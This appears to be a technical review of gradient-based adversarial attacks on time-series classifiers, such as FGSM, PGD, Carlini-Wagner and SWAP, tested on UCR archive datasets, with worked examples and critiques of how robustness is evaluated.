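The ItalyPowerDemand dataset contains records of electricity demand, which the classifier has to assign to the winter or summer half of the year. In the 2019 experiments of Ismail Fawaz and colleagues, it was the second hardest of 85 datasets for both FGSM and BIM to attack. Both attacks largely failed at the default ε of 0.1 and needed at least 0.3, which allows a change of 0.3 standard deviations at every point, or up to 1.47 in L2 distance.

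Ismail Fawaz and colleagues explain that fewer points leave the attacker less perturbation to add. This is true in absolute terms, since an attacker would need ε = 0.46 to reach FordA's total of 2.24 on 24 points. But relative to the series, the limit is 10% for both, so the total alone doesn't determine an attack's effect, which depends on how far the perturbation moves the network's output.

To a first approximation, the best L-infinity perturbation raises the loss by

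ε·Σₜ |∂J/∂xₜ|

so the question becomes how this sum of absolute gradients depends on T. If the average gradient per point stayed the same, the sum would grow in proportion to T, as in Goodfellow's linear model. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves slower growth for many standard architectures. Before training, the sum grows with the square root of the number of inputs. On that reckoning a 500-point series is about 4.6 times as vulnerable as a 24-point one at the same ε.

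Even this may not apply fully to the networks that researchers attack most. The ResNet ends by averaging its last layer over time, which divides each step's contribution by T. If the attacker can shift that layer's value at every step by c, the average shifts by c whether there are 24 steps or 500. Length could still matter through the receptive field. Each value in the last layer depends on up to 40 input points, but ItalyPowerDemand has only 24, and the rest of the window is padding that the attacker can't change. If this were the only effect of length, series would stop getting easier to attack beyond about 40 points.

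The apparent effect of length may also reflect how far apart the classes lie. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues note that three simulated datasets, CBF, TwoPatterns and SyntheticControl, were among the six hardest to attack, and suggest that their human-designed classes resist small changes. These series are fairly short, with 128, 128 and 60 points, but their classes are also easy to separate. A plain DTW nearest-neighbour classifier correctly labels at least 99% of each test set, and 95% of the ItalyPowerDemand test set.

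One could test this by resampling the same series to several lengths, training a network at each length and attacking all of them with the same ε. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) made a similar comparison across image datasets with a wide range of input sizes and found that adversarial examples consistently became easier to build as the size increased. It does not settle whether the cause is high-dimensional geometry and the data or the architecture of the networks. For time series, SmoothSubspace in the 2018 archive would be an even more extreme case than ItalyPowerDemand, with only 15 points per series.

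### Does the true class survive?

A budget is supposed to guarantee that the altered series still deserves its original label. Anyone can check this by eye for a photograph of a stop sign, but few people can identify a type of bean from its spectrum.

For some datasets, such as Coffee, the label records where the series came from, which no edit can change. For others, the label describes the shape of the series. In the simulated dataset BME, a small bell-shaped bump near the beginning of the series puts it in one class, a bump near the end in another, and no bump in the third. An attacker whose L-infinity budget exceeds the height of the bump can erase it, and a classifier that then answers "no bump" is right. Even when the label records origin, an altered record of winter electricity demand can look exactly like a typical summer day, and no classifier could then be expected to label it as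 winter.

*Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features* (2022) argues that ordinary norms are a poor guide to how large a change to allow, and limits changes in statistics of the series instead. In its experiments, some attacked series were further from their originals, in both L2 and L-infinity distance, than series of two different classes were from each other. This is a good reason not to treat a budget as a guarantee that the true class stays the same, but it doesn't show that the attacks changed the class. Classes often overlap in these distances without any attack. On Ham, for example, the archive's Euclidean nearest-neighbour baseline misclassifies 40% of test spectra because the closest training spectrum belongs to the other class.

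In one study of attacks on InceptionTime, the researchers checked in two ways whether a perturbed series kept its true class. For a dataset that people can read, they used 20,000 recordings of digits written in the air. A smooth attack changed the network's label for 82.9% of the digits, and the researchers reported no visible difference between the original and perturbed ones. For datasets that people can't read, they used a nearest-neighbour classifier with DTW in place of human judgement. If it gave a series the same label before and after the attack, they took the true class to be unchanged.

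On most datasets, the judge's labels stayed the same for the majority of series. On three datasets, EOGVerticalSignal, GunPointOldVersusYoung and MelbournePedestrian, the judge assigned every perturbed series to one class, and the researchers concluded that the underlying classes had changed. They give the total number of datasets first as 22 and later as 23, and say classes were preserved on 19. However, they name only 21 datasets, including 18 where the labels stayed the same and the three where they did not.

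### Is DTW a fair judge?

A classifier used to judge attacked series should classify the original series correctly, but DTW nearest-neighbour classifiers often don't. The table gives their baseline accuracies on the archive's clean data, as *Time Series Classification through Diffeomorphic Time Warping (DiffTW)* reproduces them. The warping window limits how far DTW may shift one series against the other.

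| Dataset | Classes | Unlimited window | Tuned window | Labels after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoPatterns | 4 | 100.0% | 99.9% | mostly held |
| FreezerSmallTrain | 2 | 75.9% | 67.6% | mostly held |
| Ham | 2 | 46.7% | 60.0% | mostly held |
| InlineSkate | 7 | 38.4% | 38.7% | mostly held |
| InsectWingbeatSound | 11 | 35.5% | 58.5% | mostly held |
| GunPointOldVersusYoung | 2 | 83.8% | 96.5% | collapsed |
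| EOGVerticalSignal | 12 | 44.8% | 47.5% | collapsed |

The judge is very accurate on TwoPatterns, so its label is some evidence of a perturbed series' true class. On Ham, its accuracy with an unlimited window is below 50%, so an unchanged label is very weak evidence that the series still represents ham of the same origin.

FreezerSmallTrain shows another weakness. The dataset contains the power demand of two freezers, and Dau and colleagues point out that the two classes differ only in a subtle detail shortly after the fiftieth point. They warn that methods that compare whole series, such as a Euclidean nearest-neighbour classifier, may do little better than always guessing the more common class. A perturbation could remove the detail that distinguishes the freezers while hardly changing the DTW distances. The judge's label would then stay the same even though the series no longer showed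 which freezer it came from.

There is also a more general reason why such a judge tends to keep its labels. Suppose it uses Euclidean distance, and let a be the closest training series with the same label as its verdict and b the closest with any other. Adding r can lengthen the distance to a by at most ‖r‖₂ and shorten the distance to b by at most the same amount. The label therefore cannot change as long as

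d(x, b) − d(x, a) > 2‖r‖₂

DTW lacks this exact guarantee because it violates the triangle inequality, on which the argument depends, but it tends to behave similarly. An unchanged label may only mean that the perturbation was small compared with the gaps between series. Karim's group showed that the judge can also be attacked. The perturbations in this test targeted InceptionTime, so one could equally say that the labels stayed the same because the attack failed to transfer.

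The three collapses are weak evidence for the opposite conclusion. GunPointOldVersusYoung has two classes, recordings from 2003 and from 2018. If the attack had turned each class into the other, the judge would have swapped the labels. Instead, it assigned every series to one class, so the series already in that class kept their labels.

A difference in scale would produce this pattern. If the perturbed series were z-normalised and the training series were raw, every perturbed series would lie near zero, and the same few training series with low values would be closest to nearly all of them. All three collapsed datasets are among the 43 added to the archive in 2018, some of which were in raw form. The only other dataset named in the test that was added then is FreezerSmallTrain. If three of the 21 datasets had collapsed at random, the chance of all three being among those four would be about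 0.3%. The scale explanation is still only a guess. *Time Series Classification through Diffeomorphic Time Warping (DiffTW)* had to normalise GunPointOldVersusYoung, but it lists no such step for EOGVerticalSignal and did not use MelbournePedestrian.

Simulated datasets would allow a cleaner test than nearest-neighbour comparisons. If a known random process generates each class, one can calculate how probable the altered series is under each class and check whether the original label is still the most likely.

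## How does an attacker turn the gradient into a perturbation?

An attacker looks for the perturbation r that maximises the model's loss J(x + r, y) within the budget ‖r‖ ≤ ε. The exact solution usually can't be found for a deep network, so attackers use the gradient to find an approximate one. Their methods differ in how often they compute the gradient, how far they move the input each time and which loss they use.

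### One step: FGSM and FGM

For a small perturbation, the loss is roughly linear:

J(x + r, y) ≈ J(x, y) + Σₜ gₜrₜ, where g = ∇ₓJ(x, y)

The attacker can only influence the sum. Under an L-infinity budget, each rₜ can take any value from −ε to ε regardless of the others, so the best choice is ε where gₜ is positive and −ε where it is negative. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

r = ε·sign(g), with a predicted gain of ε·Σₜ|gₜ|

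Under an L2 budget, the points compete for a shared total. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum can't exceed ‖g‖₂·‖r‖₂, and it reaches that limit only when r points in the same direction as g. The best step is then the fast gradient method (FGM):

r = ε·g/‖g‖₂, with a predicted gain of ε·‖g‖₂

The table uses a series of four points with gradient (0.4, −0.1, 0.2, 0) and ε = 0.1. It compares the sign step, which has an L2 length of 0.173, with an L2 step of the same length and with the plain gradient scaled to fit the L-infinity budget.

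| Step | Perturbation | Largest change | Predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign step (FGSM) | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.070 |
| L2 step of the same length (FGM) | (0.151, −0.038, 0.076, 0) | 0.151 | 0.079 |
| Gradient scaled to ε | (0.1, −0.025, 0.05, 0) | 0.1 | 0.053 |

The L2 step increases the loss more because it mostly changes the first point, where the loss is most sensitive, but it moves that point by 1.5 times the L-infinity budget. Scaling the gradient down to fit the budget leaves most of it unused at the second and third points.

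The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents the software that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues adapted, prints the FGSM formula without the sign function. Implementing the formula as printed would move the first point by only 0.04, and by even less on a series with a smaller gradient. The attack would then look weak even if the model were not robust.

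FGSM is exact for a two-class linear model with a logistic output, because the gradient has the same signs everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. With more classes, usually no single perturbation lines up with the weights of every class, even in a linear model.

A deep network built from ReLUs is linear within small regions of the input space, but its slope changes at the borders between them. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined the straight lines from images to their FGSM versions and found that the slope changes more often along these lines than in random directions. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation of adversarial examples. That seems too strong, since many small changes can leave the overall slope much the same,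 and FGSM often works. But the finding suggests that the gradient at x becomes unreliable as the input moves away from x, which is a good reason to recompute it along the way.

### Many small steps: BIM and PGD

Kurakin and others did this in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), which introduced the basic iterative method (BIM). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, popularised a version with a random starting point, projected gradient descent (PGD). For an L-infinity budget, both follow the same steps:

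1. Set every rₜ to zero (BIM), or draw it at random between −ε and ε (PGD).
2. Compute g, the gradient of the loss at x + r.
3. Add α·sign(gₜ) to each rₜ, where α is the step size.
4. Set any rₜ above ε to ε and any rₜ below −ε to −ε.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until N steps are complete, then return x + r.

Step 4, the projection, moves r to the nearest perturbation within the budget. For an L2 budget, the attacker adds α·g/‖g‖₂ in step 3 and, in step 4, multiplies r by ε/‖r‖₂ if ‖r‖₂ exceeds ε. Attacks on images also clip the perturbed image to the range of valid pixel values.

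A small extension of the four-point example shows why the repeated gradients help. Suppose the perturbation changes the loss by exactly

0.4r₁ − 0.1r₂ + 0.2r₃ + 6r₁r₂

At r = 0, the gradient is still (0.4, −0.1, 0.2, 0). The new last term is larger when the first two points move in the same direction, but it doesn't affect the gradient at the starting point. FGSM uses only that gradient, so it moves the two points in opposite directions and gains 0.010 instead of the predicted 0.070.

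BIM with α = 0.05 starts in the same direction and reaches (0.05, −0.05, 0.05, 0) after one step. The gradient for the second point is now −0.1 + 6 × 0.05 = 0.2, so BIM starts moving that point up instead of down. The gain rises from 0.020 after the first step to 0.060, 0.085 and finally 0.110 at (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0), which is the largest gain possible within the budget.

A random start can help or hurt the attack. If the first two changes both start at −0.08, their gradients are negative, and small steps lead to (−0.1, −0.1) with a gain of 0.050. The attack then stays there, because moving either point slightly back towards zero lowers the loss. Attackers therefore often run PGD from several starting points and keep the best result.

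In 2017 experiments on images, the extra steps made attacks more successful. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017), FGSM fooled the image network Inception v3 on 72.3% of images, and its iterated form did so on 100%. The difference was smaller on networks that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attacks. Their accuracy on small colour photographs was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% with 20.

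Taking more steps also fits the perturbation more closely to one model and one exact input. Dong, Liao and colleagues found that perturbations made on Inception v3 fooled a ResNet 25.3% of the time with FGSM and 16.2% with its iterated version. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), Kurakin's group also found that FGSM's images survived printing and photographing better than those from iterative attacks. The attack that works best on a file of measurements may therefore not work best for an attacker who has to act through a sensor.

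### How large should the steps be?

If N·α is less than ε, BIM can't change any point by the full ε. For example, ten steps of 0.001 move a point by at most 0.01. A common choice is α = ε/N, which allows a total change of exactly ε and so makes projection unnecessary. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) points out that PGD still needs projection, because it starts from a random perturbation and doesn't limit the step size in this way.

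With N steps of size ε/N, a point reaches the limit ε only if every step moves it in the same direction, so the attack cannot fully make up for a wrong step. In the example, four steps of 0.025 move the second point the wrong way once and the right way three times, so it ends at 0.05 instead of 0.1, and the gain is 0.085 instead of 0.110.

With a random start, a perturbation may have further to go to reach the edge of the allowed range. For handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 with ε = 0.3, which add up to 0.4. A pixel whose perturbation starts at −0.3 can therefore reach at most 0.1, and a third of all starting values are too low to reach the upper limit of 0.3. When they ran 100 steps, the accuracy of their trained network fell from 93.2% to 91.8%, and 20 restarts reduced it to 89.3%.

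Steps that are too large cause a different failure. With α = 0.2 in the example, twice the budget, every step moves each point to the opposite edge of the allowed range or leaves it where it is. The perturbation alternates between (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0), which raises the loss by 0.010, and (−0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0), which lowers it by 0.090, so more steps don't help. An attacker should at least return the best perturbation found instead of the last one.

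Chiang, Geiping and colleagues (2019) found in *WITCHcraft* that iterative attacks without restarts are very sensitive to the step size, so they draw the step size at random. This beat ordinary PGD on two image datasets without using more computation.

**Momentum** steadies the direction instead. Dong, Liao and colleagues keep a running total of past gradients, m, and step along its sign:

m ← μ·m + g/‖g‖₁, then r ← r + α·sign(m)

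The decay factor μ determines how much of the old total is kept, and μ = 0 gives BIM. Dividing by ‖g‖₁ stops a single step with an unusually large gradient from dominating the total. Suppose the scaled gradient at one point alternates between 0.3 and −0.2. BIM moves the point up and then back down by the same amount. With μ = 1, the total goes 0.3, 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and stays positive, so the point keeps rising.

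The paper's introduction says that momentum raises success rates in both white-box and transfer attacks, but the results support only the claim about transfer. Against the four ordinary image networks, white-box success rates were 98.6% to 100% without momentum and 98.5% to 100% with it. The transfer rate from Inception v3 to Inception v4 rose from 22.8% to 48.8%. White-box success rates on these networks had almost no room to improve, so momentum could still help white-box attacks against a harder target.

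**AutoPGD**, described in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), combines momentum with a step size that adjusts automatically. It starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the allowed region from one side to the other. Each move is three-quarters the new projected step and one-quarter the previous move. The algorithm checks its progress at fixed points, which in a run of 100 steps are steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, it returns to the best perturbation so far.

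This would fix the oscillating attack in the example. If we leave out momentum for simplicity, the attack alternates at a step size of 0.2, which triggers a halving to 0.1. At 0.1 it alternates between gains of 0.010 and 0.020, so the step size is halved again. Steps of 0.05 from the best point so far then lead to the maximum of 0.110.

Croce and Hein compared AutoPGD with six versions of PGD on 43 image models trained for robustness. When all the attacks used cross-entropy loss, AutoPGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. The average improvement was small, with accuracy under attack at 54.0% for AutoPGD and 54.8% for the strongest fixed-step version. AutoPGD's main benefit is that nobody has to guess a step size for each model, which is very useful for an archive of 128 datasets. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues used the CleverHans defaults for BIM's step size and number of steps on all 85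 of their datasets.

### The smallest change that works: Carlini-Wagner

The attacks so far fix a budget and maximise the loss. Other attacks look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turn this into a single expression to minimise:

‖r‖₂² + c·φ(x + r)

For a target class t, the second part is the logit margin

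φ = max(maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ − zₜ + κ, 0)

φ measures how far the target class's logit is below the highest other logit, plus a margin κ. With κ = 0, φ reaches zero when the two logits are equal. With a larger κ, φ reaches zero only when the target's logit is higher by κ, which makes the label less likely to change back after rounding or on another model. For example, if the logits are 2 and 0 and the second class is the target, φ is 2 for κ = 0 and 3 for κ = 1.

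The constant c sets how much weight the attack gives to changing the label relative to keeping the perturbation small. Suppose the margin is 2 and moving a distance d in the best direction reduces it by 4d. Up to d = 0.5, where the margin reaches zero, the attack minimises d² + c·(2 − 4d). Setting the derivative to zero gives d = 2c. With c = 0.1, the attack stops at d = 0.2 and the label stays the same. The smallest c that works is 0.25. On a curved network, a c that is much too large can send the search well past the boundary. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the manual of another attack library, therefore describes a binary search for the smallest successful c.

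Carlini and Wagner attacked images, so every value of x + r had to lie between 0 and 1. They guaranteed this by writing each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searching over w, which can be any number. A z-normalised series has no fixed range, so an attacker can drop the substitution and search over r directly. Keeping the image limits would raise every value below the series' mean to 0, a far larger change than the attacker intends. If a sensor can only output values between a and b, the substitution a + (b − a)·½(tanh(w) + 1) enforces those limits.

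One study that adapted the Carlini-Wagner attack to InceptionTime removed the pixel limits, aimed for the class with the second-highest probability, and set c to 1 for every series. With a fixed c, the attack can fail on series that need a larger value and perturb others more than a smaller value would. The study's comparison with its own attacks therefore understates how well the original Carlini-Wagner method performs.

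A minimum-perturbation attack produces an L2 distance for each series, so a single run shows how many labels would change at any L2 budget, whereas PGD would need a separate run for each ε. These L2 distances don't carry over directly to an L-infinity budget.

DeepFool reaches a similar goal with less searching. It treats the boundary between two classes as flat near x. If the correct class leads by m logits, and w is the gradient of that lead, the nearest point on the flat boundary is at

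r = −m·w/‖w‖₂²

which has length m/‖w‖₂. DeepFool moves there, recomputes the gradients and repeats until the label changes. ElasticNet adds an L1 penalty to the Carlini-Wagner expression, which favours changing only a few points. Kocal, Gungor and colleagues (2025), in *ReLATE+*, used both of these against 14 time-series architectures, along with FGSM, BIM, the momentum method and AutoPGD, so the full image toolkit now runs on series.

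### Which loss to use

A PGD attack can fail even with enough steps of the right size if it maximizes the wrong loss. On the 43 models, Croce and Hein reduced average accuracy from 54.0% to 48.5% by changing AutoPGD's loss, a much larger drop than the automatic step size produced.

Mądry and colleagues had been more optimistic about PGD. They ran it from 100,000 random starts on each of several images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered, even though the perturbations were far apart. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much better maxima. The clustering is good evidence that restarts alone add little on those networks. But they used cross-entropy as the loss, so the experiment couldn't show that a different loss would lead to more wrong labels.

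The trouble with cross-entropy is saturation. For two classes, its gradient is

(1 − p_y)·(∇ₓz_other − ∇ₓz_y)

where p_y is the probability of the correct class. The factor in front shrinks very quickly as the logits move apart:

| Logits | 1 − p_y |
|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 0.12 |
| 20 and 0 | 0.000000002 |
| 200 and 0 | about 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to 0 |

Sign-based attacks can still work in the second row, because the sign of a tiny number is still +1 or −1. Methods that use the gradient's size, such as plain gradient descent, stall there. In the third row, every entry of the gradient is exactly zero, and so is its sign. FGSM then returns the original series, and so does BIM after any number of steps. PGD makes progress only if its random start lands where the gradient isn't zero.

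Long training on a small dataset makes zero gradients more likely. Once a network classifies all its training series correctly, it can still lower its loss by making the logits larger. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues trained their ResNet for 1,500 epochs, or passes through the training set, and some of those sets hold only a few dozen series. An attacker can easily check for the problem by counting the zeros in the gradient. Classifiers built on random kernels can also have zero gradients, but changing the loss doesn't help there because the cause is a counting step in the classifier.

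Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on an image model with 81.3% accuracy. AutoPGD with cross-entropy reduced accuracy only to 79.7%, whereas a loss based on differences between logits reduced it to 41.2%. They also ran ordinary PGD with cross-entropy after dividing the model's logits by 10, 100 or 1,000. The division doesn't change any predicted label, but it restored the gradients and made the attack far more effective.

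*Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) found that the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on every image with its usual objective on the logits. When the researchers computed the objective after the softmax instead, the success rate fell to 88.6%, or 93.4% on a network trained with a penalty on large weights. Using the logits had also mattered in 2016, when Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded every time against defensive distillation. This training method, meant to protect networks, had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

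An untargeted PGD attack can use the logit margin too, by maximising

maxᵢ≠ᵧ zᵢ − z_y

The margin loss, which is the highest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit, is positive exactly when the predicted label is wrong. For two classes, its gradient points in the same direction as that of cross-entropy but lacks the factor that shrinks towards zero when the model is confident in the true class. The two losses therefore produce identical sign steps on two-class datasets such as Coffee and FordA, unless rounding has turned the cross-entropy gradient into zeros. With more classes the directions differ, because cross-entropy pushes towards all the wrong classes in proportion to their probabilities, while the margin loss pushes only towards the wrong class with the highest logit.

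Croce and Hein's difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss divides the margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. For logits of 5, 3 and 1 with the first class correct, the loss is −2/4 = −0.5, and multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change it. DLR needs at least three classes and its targeted version needs at least four, so neither works on the many two-class datasets in the UCR archive. The plain margin is the natural replacement there.

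### KL divergence and SWAP

Some attacks designed for time series use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If p is the model's output for the original series and p′ its output for the altered one, the attacker maximises

D(p, p′) = Σₖ pₖ·log(pₖ/p′ₖ)

The KL divergence needs no label. Its gradient, Σₖ (p′ₖ − pₖ)·∇ₓzₖ, is the cross-entropy gradient with the model's own probabilities in place of the correct label. At r = 0 the two distributions are identical and the gradient is zero, so FGSM can't use this loss and an iterative attack has to start from a random perturbation. The KL divergence also saturates when the model is very confident, because it is then almost the same as cross-entropy with the predicted label.

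Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *SWAP*, argue that an earlier attack of this family did not really maximise the divergence. According to them, it picked another class at random and pushed the model towards that. A random class may start with a very low logit, so the attack needs a large perturbation or fails. They aim for the runner-up instead. SWAP takes the two highest probabilities, p₁ and p₂, and sets a target distribution in which they trade places:

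p₁ → 0.48·(p₁ + p₂) and p₂ → 0.52·(p₁ + p₂)

SWAP sets a target output in which the second most likely class becomes slightly more likely than the top class, and all other probabilities keep their original values. For an output of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the target is (0.432, 0.468, 0.1). SWAP then minimises the KL divergence between this target and the model's output, plus a small penalty on the size of the perturbation r. It takes 1,000 gradient steps and clips the result to ε = 0.1.

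At the first step, the loss has a slope of 0.7 − 0.432 = 0.268 with respect to the leading class's logit, −0.268 with respect to the runner-up's and 0 with respect to the third class's. Gradient descent therefore pushes the leader down and the runner-up up with equal strength, and doesn't push the third class. Ordinary cross-entropy with the runner-up as its target would have slopes of 0.7, −0.8 and 0.1, and would keep pushing until the runner-up's probability was close to 1. SWAP's gradient shrinks to zero just past the decision boundary, when the runner-up leads by log(0.52/0.48), or 0.08 logits.

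This makes SWAP close to a Carlini-Wagner attack that targets the runner-up class with κ = 0.08. The main difference is that SWAP is also designed to keep the other classes' scores unchanged, which isn't necessary for changing the label and may use up some of the perturbation. SWAP also gives the runner-up such a small lead over the original class that rounding the series could reverse some successful attacks.

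SWAP avoids saturation because its slope for the leading class is still about 0.52 when the model gives that class a probability of almost 1. Any targeted cross-entropy attack also avoids saturation, because its slope for the target's logit is close to −1 when the target's probability is close to 0. Another simple remedy for a very confident model is therefore to run a targeted attack toward the runner-up class.

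The size penalty is harder to reproduce because Dong, Zheng and colleagues call it an L2 norm but define it as the sum of absolute values, which is the L1 norm. A related attack penalises jumps between neighbouring points. This makes the perturbation smoother, but the attack succeeds somewhat less often.

### Generators that need no gradient

All these attacks start from scratch for each series. *GENADA* instead trains a second network, the generator G, to turn a series into a perturbation in one forward pass. During training the perturbation is

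r = ε·tanh(G(x))

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, r stays within the L-infinity budget. During training, the target classifier's weights stay fixed, and backpropagation through the classifier updates the generator's weights to make the classifier prefer the wrong one of two labels. After training, the sign function replaces tanh, so every point moves by the full ε, as in FGSM. The sign function can't be used during training because its derivative is zero almost everywhere.

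An iterative version, iGENADA, applies the generator T times, moving by at most ε/T each time. To save memory, training backpropagates only through the last three applications. A "distilled" version trains the generator to reproduce iterated FGSM perturbations, computed once for the training set, by minimising the squared error. This version keeps tanh after training because an iterative attack leaves some perturbation values between −ε and ε, which the sign function cannot produce.

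The experiments used three two-class datasets from the UCR archive and budgets of 0.3 to 0.4, at least three times the usual 0.1. The attacked models were a recurrent network (LSTM), a transformer (PatchTST) and a convolutional network (ResCNN). Iterated FGSM used ten steps. The table gives the share of test series whose label changed.

| Dataset and target | FGSM | Iterated FGSM | GENADA | iGENADA |
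|---|---|---|---|---|
| PowerCons, LSTM | 36.1% | 11.3% | 18.5% | 67.4% |
| PowerCons, PatchTST | 38.2% | 67.4% | 66.1% | 57.2% |
| PowerCons, ResCNN | 38.2% | 88.7% | 45.6% | 74.4% |
| GunPoint, LSTM | 53.3% | 82.0% | 71.3% | 77.3% |
| GunPoint, PatchTST | 87.6% | 96.9% | 77.3% | 90.7% |
| GunPoint, ResCNN | 6.4% | 98.9% | 87.3% | 77.3% |
| Strawberry, LSTM | 82.4% | 87.3% | 78.9% | 75.7% |
| Strawberry, PatchTST | 62.9% | 89.3% | 95.1% | 90.0% |
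| Strawberry, ResCNN | 22.7% | 96.9% | 97.3% | 53.0% |
| Average | 47.5% | 79.9% | 70.8% | 73.7% |

GENADA beats FGSM in six of the nine cases but iterated FGSM in only three. Even these counts favor GENADA a little, because each of its figures is the best result among several generator architectures. On the ResCNN trained on GunPoint, FGSM changed 6.4% of labels and ten steps of iterated FGSM changed 98.9%, so a single-step test can make a classifier look far more robust than it is.

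The first row is unusual because ten steps with the classifier's own gradients changed only 11.3% of the labels, fewer than one step did, while iGENADA changed 67.4%. Perturbations that fool the LSTM evidently exist within the budget, but the iterated attack using the LSTM's own gradients failed to find them. It might have found them with a better step size, restarts or a different loss.

GENADA also includes a theorem that bounds how far the generator's average loss falls short of the best possible. One assumption is that some generator can come arbitrarily close to the best perturbation for every series. But the best perturbation can jump from one corner of the budget to another between two nearly identical series, and a continuous network can't reproduce such a jump. The theorem therefore gives little assurance about real classifiers.

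### What each attack costs

An attack's computation is naturally measured in gradient evaluations, each of which is one forward and one backward pass through the classifier for one series. Momentum and AutoPGD add almost no computation beyond these passes.

| Attack | Gradient evaluations per series | Example |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, FGM | 1 | 1 |
| BIM, PGD, momentum, AutoPGD | number of steps | 100 |
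| PGD with restarts | steps × starts | 100 × 20 = 2,000 |
| DeepFool | steps × classes | 5 × 10 = 50 |
| SWAP | number of steps | 1,000 |
| Carlini-Wagner | steps × values of c | 1,000 × 10 = 10,000 |
| GENADA | none after training | 0 |

The PGD with restarts and SWAP examples use settings from the experiments above, and the DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner examples are illustrative. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) describes another minimum-perturbation attack, FAB, which needs one backward and two forward passes per step.

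GENADA's count of zero gradient evaluations leaves out training. Strawberry has 613 training series, so training the single-step generator for up to 200 epochs takes up to 122,600 gradient evaluations. Ten-step iterated FGSM could attack 12,260 series with that many, and Strawberry's test set has only 370. A generator suits an attacker who wants to perturb a long stream of series quickly, or who will later lose access to the gradients. For a one-off robustness test, it is weaker on average and takes more computation.

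Ismail Fawaz and colleagues recommend FGSM for real-time attacks because BIM takes longer. Speed is a poor reason to rely on FGSM when measuring robustness, at least on small datasets, where even a long iterative attack can take fewer gradient evaluations than training. A 1,000-step attack on the 28 test spectra in the Coffee dataset takes 28,000 gradient evaluations, while 1,500 epochs of training on its 28 training spectra take 42,000.

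## How often do these attacks fool convolutional and inception-style networks?

In studies that cover most of the UCR archive, gradient attacks with no penalty on size fool convolutional and inception-style classifiers on 44% to 91% of test series. Architecture alone can't explain this range, because success against InceptionTime varies from 44% to 74% between groups that attacked it on the same 128 datasets.

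### A ResNet on 85 datasets

In 2019 experiments by Ismail Fawaz and colleagues with ε = 0.1, FGSM lowered the ResNet's accuracy by an average of 43.2 percentage points and BIM by 56.89. The falls were reported as percentages, but the results for the Beef dataset show that they are percentage points, because its falls of 56.7% and 66.7% equal 17 and 20 of its 30 test series. With the average falls, a classifier that starts at 80% accuracy would finish at about 37% after FGSM and 23% after BIM. The attacks used predicted labels and corrected some of the classifier's errors, so the falls in accuracy understate how many predictions changed.

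A Wilcoxon signed-rank test confirmed that BIM was the stronger attack (p ≤ 10⁻¹⁵). The test ranks the differences between the two attacks by size and checks whether they consistently favour one of them. With the normal approximation that statistical software commonly uses for samples of this size, 10⁻¹⁵ is about the smallest p-value that 85 pairs can produce, so BIM probably did better on nearly every dataset.

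The group also looked at what the perturbations did inside the network. They projected the 128 averages that the pooling layer computes for each series onto a plane, preserving the distances between series as closely as possible. BIM moved the Ham spectra towards the other class. FGSM cut accuracy on Coffee from 100% to 50% and moved the spectra towards the border between the two classes.

The datasets that resisted best were mostly simulated or short, such as CBF and ItalyPowerDemand. Some of this resistance may depend on the attack. Tariq, Le and Woo (2022), in *Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models' Adversarial Vulnerability*, tried five attacks on UCR classifiers. For one of their networks, the results on two short datasets and one longer one were:

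| Dataset | Points per series | No attack | FGSM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SonyAIBORobotSurface | 70 | 97% | 84% | 82% | 5% |
| MoteStrain | 84 | 91% | 80% | 78% | 10% |
| Plane | 144 | 100% | 40% | 11% | 0% |

The classifiers for the two short datasets look fairly robust against PGD, but Carlini-Wagner fools them almost every time. Carlini-Wagner has no fixed limit on the size of its changes, so it may have made larger ones. That would fit the ItalyPowerDemand result, where both attacks needed an ε of at least 0.3.

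Results on the same dataset can also differ widely between studies. On SmallKitchenAppliances, FGSM lowered the 2019 ResNet's accuracy by 38.4 points, whereas Tariq and colleagues reported that accuracy rose from 43% without an attack to 53% after FGSM.

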